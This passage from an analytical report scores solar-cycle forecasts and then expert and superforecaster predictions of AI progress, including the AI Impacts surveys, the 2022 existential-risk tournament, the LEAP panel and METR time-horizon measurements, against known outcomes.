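With 273 spotless days in 2019, Li's rule gave about 150 ± 20, much closer to the outcome. Yet the correlation behind it was only −0.37 over 18 cycles, and Pesnell calculated a 13% chance that it was spurious. A method with a weak basis can be right once, so it should be trusted only after it is right again on cycles not used to develop it. Li's rule has been tested on only one such cycle.

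### Why the polar field fell short

Polar field forecasts did better over Cycles 24 and 25 together than on Cycle 25 alone. Svalgaard's were 8% too low for Cycle 24 and 20% too low for Cycle 25, while the climatological forecasts missed by 39% and 11%. Pooling the squared percentage errors gives Svalgaard a skill of about 0.7 relative to climatology, though this selects one of the method's best-known users after the results were known.

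Karak suggests that many forecasters of Cycle 25 used the polar field before it had finished growing. That may explain some of the early forecasts, but it cannot be the main reason the group's forecasts were too low. Forecasts that used the field measured at minimum gave 120 (Hathaway and Upton) and 128 (Svalgaard), close to the group's average of 122.

A second possible cause is poor measurement. Instruments on or near the Earth view the Sun's poles almost edge-on and record only the part of the magnetic field that points towards them. In *Prediction of the Solar Polar Fields in 2026*, Wang, Jiang and Luo (2025) estimated the full field by dividing the Wilcox observatory's readings by 0.2482, which multiplies any error by about four. They then scaled the result by 1.37 to match a satellite's measurements. The researchers expect data from Solar Orbiter to help, because this European spacecraft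 has moved out of the plane in which the planets orbit and now sees the poles from a better angle.

The relation between the Sun's polar magnetic field and the peak of the next cycle rests on very few cases, since direct measurements cover only four cycles. The indirect measures that extend the record back to Cycle 15 are irregular and imprecise. When Karak used the relation to recompute Cycles 15 to 22, some results were far off. He also thinks the relation may not be linear, and forecasters disagree about when to measure the field.

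The meridional circulation adds more uncertainty, because its speed varies. Wang and colleagues ran their surface model with two versions of this flow, adjusting how fast the field spreads so that both runs gave the same overall dipole strength. The run with the slower flow, which they had tuned to the observations, matched the polar fields of 2020 to 2025. The run with a widely used older version was far off from 2023 onward.

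Hazra and Choudhuri tried to allow for varying flow in their 2019 forecast of Cycle 25 by combining the polar field with the rate at which the previous cycle had decayed, which they took as a sign of how the flow had changed. Their forecast of 139 ± 16 was closer than the one from the polar field alone. Karak, a former student of Choudhuri's, takes this as a reason to include such variations, though one forecast that missed by less is only weak support.

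### How early a forecast can be made: Cycle 26

The physics allows forecasts no more than a few years before solar minimum. Spot groups from roughly the second half of a cycle build the polar field for the next one, so the field that seeds Cycle 26 is still forming.

Nobody can reliably calculate the polar field in advance, because it depends on the position and tilt of individual spot groups. Karak reports that about 10% of spot pairs have reversed magnetic polarities and about 30% tilt the wrong way, which weakens the polar field instead of strengthening it. The high-latitude spots of strong cycles also add little to the field. These effects remove the link between one cycle and the one after next. Karak found no significant correlation between the polar field and any cycle beyond the next, and he concludes that a forecast made before the previous cycle's maximum is "meaningless".

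After a cycle's maximum, a forecaster can simulate the remaining spots, as the four physical models did, or measure how fast the new polar field grows. Kumar and colleagues found that this growth over two years, starting one year after the field reverses, is a reasonable guide to the next peak. With polar field data up to 2016, their method gave a peak of 137 ± 23 for Cycle 25, which was 15% too low, but they published it in 2022, when the cycle was already rising.

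The early signs for Cycle 26 are hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues forecast the polar field one year ahead, from October 2025. This is easier than forecasting a whole cycle because magnetic field takes one to two years to travel from the spots to the poles, so the relevant spots had already appeared. They predicted that the northern field would shrink to about 0.7 gauss by March 2026, mainly because of spot groups with abnormal polarity. It was above 3 gauss at the same stage of Cycles 21 to 23. They predicted that the southern field would also be fairly weak, at about 2 gauss.

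Wang and colleagues warned against predicting a weak Cycle 26 from the weak field at this stage. In Cycles 21 to 24, the field six years after the start of a cycle ranged from 14% to 152% of its value at the following minimum. Applying those ratios to the current 0.7 gauss gives a northern field of 0.5 to 5 gauss at the next minimum, compared with about 4 gauss at the last one. The current field is therefore compatible with a weak Cycle 26 or with one stronger than Cycle 25.

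Forecasters have published numbers anyway. *Combining spectral analysis and narrow band pass filtering to predict solar cycle* (2025) gives a peak of about 40, half the peak of the weakest cycle on record, at the start of a new grand minimum with cycles of about eight years. No cycle since 1755 has been that short. Pesnell's objection that spectral methods can only repeat past patterns applies here. The paper also cites Rodríguez and colleagues' forecast of about 120 and Asikainen and Mantere's forecast of a cycle stronger than Cycle 25.

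In July 2026, Sandra Chapman of the University of Warwick, who had worked with McIntosh on the forecast of 233 for Cycle 25, predicted a peak of 100 to 120 for Cycle 26. According to the Royal Astronomical Society's *How Sun goes to 'sleep' could reveal space weather when it wakes* (2026), she places each cycle on a standard clock and finds a point in its decline where the most extreme space weather stops. The sunspot number at that point correlates with the height of the next peak. Cycle 25 will not reach that point for about two years, so for now she has to estimate the number.

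*Sunspot number solar cycle clock based prediction of cycle 26 maximum* (Chapman, 2026) reports a correlation above 0.8 over past cycles, with the relation explaining just over 70% of the variation in peak height. Past peaks have a standard deviation of 57 points, so the typical error is up to about 31 points, even on the cycles used to set up the rule. The predicted range of 100 to 120 is much narrower than that error implies, although the society's announcement says a weaker or stronger cycle is still possible. The announcement also describes the range as "similar to or weaker than" Cycle 25, but even 120 would be a quarter below Cycle 25's peak.

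In September, NASA's Marshall centre stated that its technique cannot yet predict the next cycle (NASA, 2026). For mission planning, it supplies the average of past cycles with statistical bounds. Pesnell had recommended much the same approach, proposing 180 ± 60 for any cycle beyond the next.

### The panels against the naive forecasts

The official panels can be scored in the same way as the methods, by comparing them with the persistence and climatological forecasts for each cycle. The climatological forecast for Cycle 22 is the average of Cycles 1 to 21. NOAA gives the average of Cycles 1 to 24 as 112.7 on Version 1, so removing the last three peaks gives

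(24 × 112.7 − 81.9 − 120.7 − 158.5) / 21 = 111.6

The same method gives 114 for Cycles 23 and 24, which matches the average Biesecker quoted alongside the 2009 forecast. The table uses the scale in use when each panel met, and the percentages can be compared across scales.

| Cycle | Actual peak | Panel | Persistence | Climatology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 (Version 1) | 158.5 | 200 (+26%) | 164.5 (+4%) | 112 (−30%) |
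| 23 (Version 1) | 120.7 | 160 (+33%) | 158.5 (+31%) | 114 (−6%) |
| 24 (Version 1) | 81.9 | 90 (+10%) | 120.7 (+47%) | 114 (+39%) |
| 25 (Version 2) | 160.9 | 115 (−29%) | 116.4 (−28%) | 179.4 (+11%) |
| **Typical error** | | **26%** | **32%** | **25%** |

Over four cycles, the panels' forecasts were about as accurate as using the average of past cycles, with a skill score of −0.03. They were more accurate than that average on Cycles 22 and 24 and less accurate on Cycles 23 and 25. The panels had a smaller typical error than persistence, which assumes each cycle will repeat the last one, but only because of Cycle 24. Persistence was at least slightly more accurate on each of the other three cycles.

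The naive forecasts were not good either. *Forecasting the solar cycle using variational data assimilation* (2025) compares Cycle 25 with Cycle 24, Cycle 23 and two averages of past cycles, and finds none of them accurate enough. But the panels had information that the naive forecasts ignored. The 1989 panel had seen about three years of its cycle, and the 2009 forecast came after the minimum. Replacing the 2009 forecast with 115, the midpoint of the panel's two 2007 forecasts, would raise the panels' typical error to 32% and lower their skill to about −0.6.

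Other reasonable choices move the score just as much. Dropping Cycle 24 lowers the panels' skill to about −1.5, and dropping Cycle 23 raises it to about +0.4. Scoring all four cycles on Version 2, multiplying each panel's number by the ratio of that cycle's two official peaks, gives about +0.25, because the recalibration made the average of past cycles a worse forecast of Cycle 24. Four cycles are too few to show whether the panels' skill is positive or negative. A panel with a 70% chance of beating the average in each cycle would still beat it in no more than two of four cycles about one time in three.

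## Expert forecasts of AI made from 2016 to 2023 and how they came out

It took 35 years to learn how the four solar forecasts came out. Forecasters of AI have built up a record faster, because they usually predict dozens of milestones at once. Two sets of their forecasts from before 2024 now have enough known outcomes to score. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, collected one set by surveying machine-learning researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, collected the other in a tournament in 2022. Unlike the solar cycle panels, neither exercise required its forecasters to agree on a number. The survey respondents never met, and AI Impacts averaged their answers. The tournament's participants argued with each other for four months.

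### Three surveys of researchers

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey conducted in May and June 2016. The team wrote to 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied. The main question was about "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022), the group put almost the same questions to a new sample from the same two conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 round, for which they contacted people who had published in six venues.

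Each respondent gave three points, such as the years by which the chance of success would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The team fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's points, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%. A separate group answered a similar question about when machines could do every occupation.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
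| Responses | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Every task: 10% chance by | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| Every task: 50% chance by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Every occupation: 10% chance by | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Every occupation: 50% chance by | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The date by which surveyed researchers gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do every task moved one year earlier in the six years to 2022, then thirteen years earlier in the next fourteen months. The obvious explanation is the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 during those months. The larger sample in 2023 doesn't explain the shift, because respondents who had published at the original two conferences gave much the same answers as the rest. Researchers who had already allowed for advances of that size would not have needed to move their date so far, so the shift suggests that the 2022 forecast was too late. It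 could also be an overreaction, and nobody can score the date itself yet.

A different team, Baobao Zhang and colleagues (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022), surveyed researchers in late 2019, between the first two AI Impacts rounds, and got a 50% date of 2060. The team also resurveyed some of the people who had answered in 2016. This group's 50% date had moved later, from 2062 to 2076, although the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant.

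### How the question changed the answer

The dates depended heavily on wording. The AI Impacts team gave half of the respondents fixed probabilities and asked for years, and gave the other half fixed years and asked for probabilities. Both sets of answers are points on the same probability curve, so they should produce the same forecast. In 2023 the 50% date was 17 years away for respondents who gave years and 34 years away for those who gave probabilities. The team did not know which version was more accurate, so it averaged them.

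Asking about occupations instead of tasks made an even bigger difference. The 50% date for occupations came 77 years later than the date for tasks in the 2016 survey, and 69 years later in the 2023 survey. These answers seem inconsistent, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks, so a machine that can do every task better than people should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap. They suggest that respondents may have been thinking of adoption instead of feasibility, or that considering specific jobs first, such as surgeon and truck driver, may have made them more cautious. Also, only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

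In 2016, researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected machines to be able to do every task within 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected this to take 74 years.

All of these gaps are wider than the thirteen-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and the widest is about six times as wide. Someone who quotes 2047 as the researchers' forecast could have quoted 2116 from the same survey. Solar forecasters had trouble with two sunspot scales, but they never disagreed by decades because of how a question was worded. Grace and colleagues count the wording effects as evidence that the forecasts are not accurate, and point out that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting.

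### Milestones that have come due

The surveys also covered narrower milestones. The 2016 survey listed 32 and defined each as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could achieve it in less than a year if it chose to. Levermore (2023), a researcher at Rethink Priorities, checked the whole list in February 2023 and judged that AI had reached ten of the milestones. The surveyed researchers' probabilities implied that it would have reached about nine by then.

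He then gave the forecasts a Brier score, a standard measure for probabilities:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and lower scores are better. The researchers scored 0.21. If they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long, they would have scored about 0.27, and if they had expected every milestone 1.5 times sooner, 0.29. So as of early 2023, they had judged the overall pace of progress well.

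The researchers were much less successful at predicting which milestones would come first. A forecaster who gave each of the 32 milestones a 28% chance (nine out of 32) would have scored 0.22. Measured against that flat forecast, the researchers had a skill of about 0.03, or perhaps 0.1 after allowing for Levermore's rounding down of their probabilities. Levermore found that AI had moved faster than they expected in text and coding and slower in games and robotics, so their errors cancelled in the total.

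Three milestones show the range of outcomes.

| Milestone | Survey | 50% date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write simple algorithms in Python from a specification and examples | 2016 | 2024 | Reached by February 2023 |
| Beat the best human players at new levels of Angry Birds | 2016 | 2019 | Not reached by February 2023 |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2016 | 2020 | Reached by February 2023 |

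The Angry Birds forecast may have been better than it looks. The question was whether a top laboratory could reach the milestone, but Levermore could count only what laboratories had done publicly, and few may have cared about the game. He acknowledges that his judgements were partly subjective, and puts the number of milestones reached at between 7 and 15.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

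The AI Impacts surveys took respondents about 15 minutes. The 2022 tournament required far more work from its participants, and it pitted AI experts against specialists in forecasting.

A superforecaster is a person with a proven record of accuracy on many scored forecasting questions. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute's report on a standing panel it launched in June 2025, most earned the title in the Good Judgment Project's forecasting tournaments, and the rest were highly accurate on Good Judgment Open, a public website for geopolitical forecasts. The report cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters stayed accurate over several years, so their records are not just luck. However, they earned those records mostly on questions about world politics that resolved within a year or two.

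From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, biological weapons, nuclear war, climate change and related threats. The participants considered 172 questions, some due by 2024 and others as late as 2100. Over four stages, they recorded forecasts, explained them in writing, discussed them in teams and revised them. For questions with a numerical answer, they gave five percentiles, from the 5th to the 95th.

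The organisers paid bonuses for accuracy and for persuading others. Because they could not score the longest forecasts until 2100, they also rewarded participants who correctly predicted what the others would say. They called this "intersubjective accuracy" and wanted to test whether it was an early sign of who could be trusted.

The median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction by then, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023). The two groups disagreed most about AI. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude that four months of argument, with money at stake, did not materially change either group's views.

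Part of the reason may be that the debate was limited. A commenter on the announcement put the dropout rate at 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts. Participants wrote that their teammates were a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, and that replies could take more than a week, by which time they had forgotten their own reasoning. The 2007 solar panel was just as divided, but within two years its members had new evidence from a late minimum and a quiet Sun, whereas the tournament's participants were arguing about events decades away.

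### The scores that AI reached

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. They covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. In September 2025 the organisers published their scoring, and they summarise it in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

Four of the AI questions concerned tests. MATH consists of problems from mathematics competitions, MMLU consists of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level, and QuALITY tests reading comprehension on long texts. The fourth question was when an AI system would first perform at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high-school students, which happened in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

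| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Both groups expected too little progress on all four, and the superforecasters were further off each time. The experts' misses were mild, since outcomes given a 43.5% or 25% chance are not very surprising. The clearest failure was the olympiad forecast, especially for the superforecasters, who had given that result about a 2.3% chance.

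The tournament's participants had an earlier example of forecasters underestimating AI progress. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) describes forecasts that Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned in 2021 from Hypermind, a forecasting platform. They predicted that the best score on MATH in mid-2022 would be about 13%. It was 50%, because Minerva, a new model, had just raised the record from 7%. In the tournament's opening stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was only 55%, five points above Minerva's score. Steinhardt thinks they missed the Minerva result, perhaps because they ran out of time. One participant did cite his experiment as "a warning to not underestimate future progress".

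Better forecasts were possible with the same public information. In July 2022 Steinhardt published probability curves for MATH and MMLU scores a year ahead. The actual scores fell near the middle of his curves, at the 41st and 66th percentiles. The combined forecast on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit predictions, did slightly better. Steinhardt had earlier thought, based on hallway conversations, that AI experts underestimated progress even more than generalists did. He now suspects that experts do better when they have to write down a number and have some incentive to be right.

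### Accuracy outside AI

On the 38 questions combined, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate, so the experts' advantage disappeared. The best and worst groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the gap between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Climate technology was one reason, because there both groups expected too much progress and the experts were further off.

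| Outcome in 2024 | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture. Someone who looked only at the AI results would therefore overrate the experts' knowledge and judge the superforecasters too harshly.

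Both groups beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. The Forecasting Research Institute also compared the participants with two simple rules. One assumed that nothing would change, like the persistence forecast for sunspots, and the other extended the current trend. But individual forecasters did not beat either rule. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules do well on both.

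The median of all the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, which would put it near the 84th percentile. There is weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend. The solar panels also combined many forecasts and had trouble beating the simplest alternatives.

Participants' accuracy on the 38 short-term questions also did not help settle the disagreement about extinction, because its correlations with their estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero.

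### One error or four

The four AI results are closer to one failure than to four separate ones, because larger language models with more training data got better at many tests at once. In Steinhardt's account of the records in June 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 held the record on MMLU, and a version of GPT-4 with extra training on mathematics held it on MATH. Anyone who underestimated GPT-4 was bound to forecast too low on both tests.

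*How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, finds that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict higher benchmark scores. The two views don't have to go together, since someone could expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still think that benchmarks reveal little about human-level AI. But a forecaster's general view of the pace of AI seems to influence many of their answers.

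A standard formula shows how much this matters. If n results have an average correlation of ρ with each other, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent results. For four results with a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.6. With a correlation of 0.8 it is 1.2. The true correlation is a guess, but it is unlikely to be near zero.

The verdict depends heavily on whether the four questions were independent. Suppose that each percentage in the table of AI outcomes is the chance that the group gave to a result at least that good. If the questions were independent, well-calibrated forecasters would do as badly as the superforecasters only about once in 130 tries, and as badly as the experts about once in eight, by Fisher's method, a standard way of combining such probabilities. If the four questions were effectively one, the chances would be about one in ten for the superforecasters,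 whose percentages average 9.7%, and one in four for the experts, whose percentages average 24.6%. The evidence against the superforecasters would then be moderate rather than strong, and there would be almost no evidence against the experts.

The olympiad question adds the most new information, because a gold medal requires full written proofs and the three benchmarks do not. Steinhardt's two good forecasts also provide little more evidence than one would, since GPT-4's results settled both. The same is true of the two misses on climate technology if high costs and slow construction held back both industries. Similarly, four physical models of solar Cycle 25 used the polar field as their main input, and all four forecasts were too low.

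The next large batch of tournament questions will be resolved in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. The outcome depends on much the same progress as the benchmark scores, so even if he does affirm it, the result would be only partly a new test of the two groups.

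## The standing expert panel on AI, 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025, when the tournament's next large batch of questions was still five years from resolution. The institute sends the same people new forecasting questions roughly every month and plans to do so for at least three years. It published the first results in November 2025. Thirteen months later, AI had reached several of the levels that the median expert expected by 2030.

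### Who answers, and how

At launch LEAP had 339 experts: 119 from think tanks and other policy organisations, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from AI companies and 68 economists. The institute looked for people policymakers were likely to consult, such as highly cited researchers and technical staff at the leading companies. It also added about 1,400 members of the American public and about 60 superforecasters, whom it found through Good Judgment, the company that keeps the list of superforecasters.

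LEAP's members answer separately and never vote, whereas the solar panels met, argued and issued one forecast. On most numerical questions, each member gives a central value and a 25th and 75th percentile. The institute publishes the median of the central values and their spread across the panel. It also repeats questions to track how the same people change their minds, while the 2019 solar panel made no provision for updating its forecast.

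Part of the panelists' pay depends on accuracy, under a proper scoring rule, which means a rule that rewards people for stating what they believe. The Brier score is one. If a panelist believes an event has probability p but reports q, the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

which is smallest when q equals p. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, about three times as long as the AI Impacts surveys took, and the median superforecaster spent 90.

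LEAP's weak point is recruitment. The institute listed about 4,000 experts, and 280 of them (7%) completed at least one survey, compared with 15 to 21% for the AI Impacts surveys. When the institute reweighted the answers to match its original target group on observable characteristics, its main conclusions did not change. But reweighting cannot correct for unrecorded traits, such as a low opinion of forecasting.

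### The first forecasts for 2030

The first three rounds covered general progress, science, and the adoption of AI. The table gives some of the median expert's forecasts, for the United States unless marked otherwise.

| Measure | Earlier level | Median expert, 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 4.1% | 18% |
| Electricity used by AI | 1% | 7% |
| Ride-hailing trips in self-driving cars | 0.27% | 20% |
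| Adults who use AI for companionship every day | 6% | 15% |
| Private investment in AI (worldwide) | $130 billion | $260 billion |

The median expert also expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of problems that might each take a mathematics doctoral student several days. The public's forecasts were lower, at 50% on FrontierMath, 10% of work hours and 12% of ride-hailing trips.

The baseline in the first row was revised after the panelists answered, a problem familiar to solar forecasters. The survey had given the current share of work hours as 2%. A later version of the underlying study put it between 1.6% and 6.6%, and the institute adopted the midpoint, 4.1%. This changed the median forecast of 18% from a ninefold increase to a little over a fourfold increase.

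To measure how unsure the panel was, the institute split the variation in the forecasts into two parts:

total variance = average variance within each person's forecast + variance between people's central values

Across all the questions that allowed it, the first part came to 49% and the second to 51%, so the experts disagreed with each other about as much as they doubted their own answers. They were widely split on the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous problems in mathematics, only one of which had been solved at the time. The median expert said 60%, a quarter of the experts said less than 30%, and another quarter said more than 81%.

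Profession explained little of this. The institute compared the four kinds of expert on every suitable question, and 32 of the 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference; chance alone would produce about 20. Superforecasters expected slightly less progress than the experts. Both groups expected much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies, who predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029.

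### A share of votes reported as a probability

In the first round the institute also described three scenarios for 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. It asked panelists what percentage of the LEAP panel would, at the end of 2030, pick each scenario as the best match for what had happened, not how likely each scenario was. The experts' average answers were 28% for slow and 23% for rapid. The white paper reported that the average expert saw a "23% chance" of a world closest to the rapid scenario.

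Critics on an online forum pointed out that a share of votes and a probability are different things. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. For LEAP, suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 10% chance, and expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% to choose it if it doesn't. The share to expect is

0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.15 = 21.5%

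That is more than twice the panelist's own probability. The institute scores these answers by squared error, so the best answer is the expected share. The share and the probability are sure to match only if the whole panel would recognise rapid progress when it came and nobody would think they saw it when it hadn't come.

The panelists may also have missed the difference, since the scenario descriptions ran to more than three pages. One superforecaster on the panel admitted that he had misread the question. Nobody can now tell how many people gave a share and how many gave a probability, so no formula can recover what the experts believed from the 23%.

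The institute defended the design by arguing that a vote can settle in 2030 whether progress was "rapid", which no measurement can, and that a vote allows it to score and pay people. It had used the same idea in its 2022 tournament, when it rewarded participants for predicting each other's answers. The staff also argued that the mistake left the paper's five main findings intact, and the critics accepted that it affected only one question out of 18. But that question was the closest to what most readers want to know. Aigazine, a news site, reported that experts were "putting 23% odds on rapid AI progress".

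By early December 2025 the institute had corrected the text. The white paper now states that the average expert thinks 23% of the panelists will say that events most closely match the rapid scenario. One critic suggested asking panelists two questions, one for their own probability and one for how the panel will vote. This seems better, because the institute could score the second answer and readers could use the first.

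Another objection was that the "slow" scenario was too fast. It included AI that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots that can load a dishwasher. The critic thought such progress very unlikely by 2030 and complained that calling it "slow" would push people's answers upward. A member of the LEAP team replied that choosing this scenario as the "best match" also covers anything slower, and that some panelists thought it had already arrived.

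### What moved in nine months

In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the panel's first round for the first time. It had asked panelists to place AI's impact on society by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of people who took part both times.

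| Group | Average level, 2025 | Average level, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts, which halved the gap between the two groups. The superforecasters' most common answer changed from a technology of the decade in 2025 to a technology of the century in 2026.

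The changes were still small. About three quarters of the panelists stayed within one level of their earlier answer, 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one. Across all the experts who answered each time, the average chance they gave that AI would be at least a technology of the millennium rose from 32% to 35%.

In the same round, the institute asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the valuable non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed. Like the scenario question, this one depends on a vote, but it avoids that question's main fault because the event is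 definite and the answer is clearly a probability.

The median expert gave it 80% and, assuming it happens, a median date of 2050. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a date of 2047. The institute's heading gave the date as a forecast that AGI will arrive by 2050, which leaves out the condition. Multiplying the two medians gives only about a 40% chance by 2050. An even chance overall would come in the late 2050s, if one draws a straight line between the experts' conditional dates of 2050 and 2065. (The result is rough, because the medians of two separate answers need not belong to the same person.)

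### Time horizons

The fastest test of the 2026 round came from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do on their own. It works out a model's time horizon in four steps:

1. METR estimates how long skilled people need for each task in a large set, most of them in software.
2. It runs the AI model on the same tasks and records which ones it completes.
3. It fits a curve that shows how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer.
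4. It finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. That length is the time horizon.

LEAP asked about a stricter version that requires 80% success, which always gives a shorter time. The best figure when the survey opened on 20 April was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic.

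Panelists also forecast when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. The experts' two answers imply an abrupt slowdown. The horizon would double about every seven months as it rose from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of 2026, then only about every three years as it rose to eight hours by the end of 2030.

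METR found no such slowdown. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), it reported that time horizons at 50% success were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. The best public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure had been about one hour.

These figures don't settle the LEAP questions, because they use 50% success and a different set of tasks. Cycle 24 forecasts were similarly hard to score because the sunspot scale changed after they were made. But if the 80% horizon grew from the May result at the same rate, it would have passed the experts' figure for the end of 2026 within about two weeks and reached eight hours around October 2026. An 80% horizon still below 3.4 hours in November would be less than an eighth of the 50% horizon.

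Models that complete half of the 27-hour tasks in METR's set have probably surpassed the programming part of the slow scenario, although freelance jobs are messier than tasks with checkable answers. Software results can't resolve the critic's doubts about household robots.

### Forecasts that AI has overtaken

The table compares the median expert's forecasts with the position in early December 2026.

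| Question | Asked | Median expert | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) in 2026 | Late 2025 | 14% | At least 33% |
| The same, by the end of 2030 | Late 2025 | 33% | Reached soon after the survey closed |
| Score on FrontierMath by 2030 | Mid-2025 | 75% | 97.6% on the hardest tier |
| AI helps to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 | August to September 2025 | 60% | Happened in November 2026 |
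| 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | April to May 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |

LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of hard programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the benchmark's hard subset soon after the survey closed on 20 December 2025, the level the median expert had expected at the end of 2030. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. The miss looks smaller when counted in problems, because the hard subset had only 15. A reader commented under the institute's post that GPT-5.2 solved five, while the previous best models had solved one each. The experts' forecast for 2026 amounted to two.

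The experts had forecast the score on FrontierMath's first three tiers of problems, and only 23% of them had expected a score of 90% or more by 2030. In September 2026, more than four years before the date in the question, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised fourth tier, which is harder, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). A model that can do this should score well above 75% on the easier tiers.

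The Millennium Prize question was resolved fastest, relative to its deadline. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) describes how it happened. The next day the community behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified it as correct. The median expert's forecast of 60% gives a respectable Brier score of 0.16, but the proof came surprisingly early. If the 60% meant a constant yearly chance up to the end of 2040, only about 7% of it fell before the day the proof appeared. The experts in the bottom quarter, who gave less than 30%, score 0.49 or worse.

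This record makes the panel look worse than it may turn out to be. A forecast for 2030 can prove too low in 2026 but can't prove too high until 2030, so any early verdict on a long-range forecast will be that it was too low. All five rows also concern mathematics or programming, so they are closer to one surprise than to five. The forecasts of work hours, electricity, self-driving cars and companionship are still open, and they depend on how fast people and companies adopt AI as well as on what it can do.

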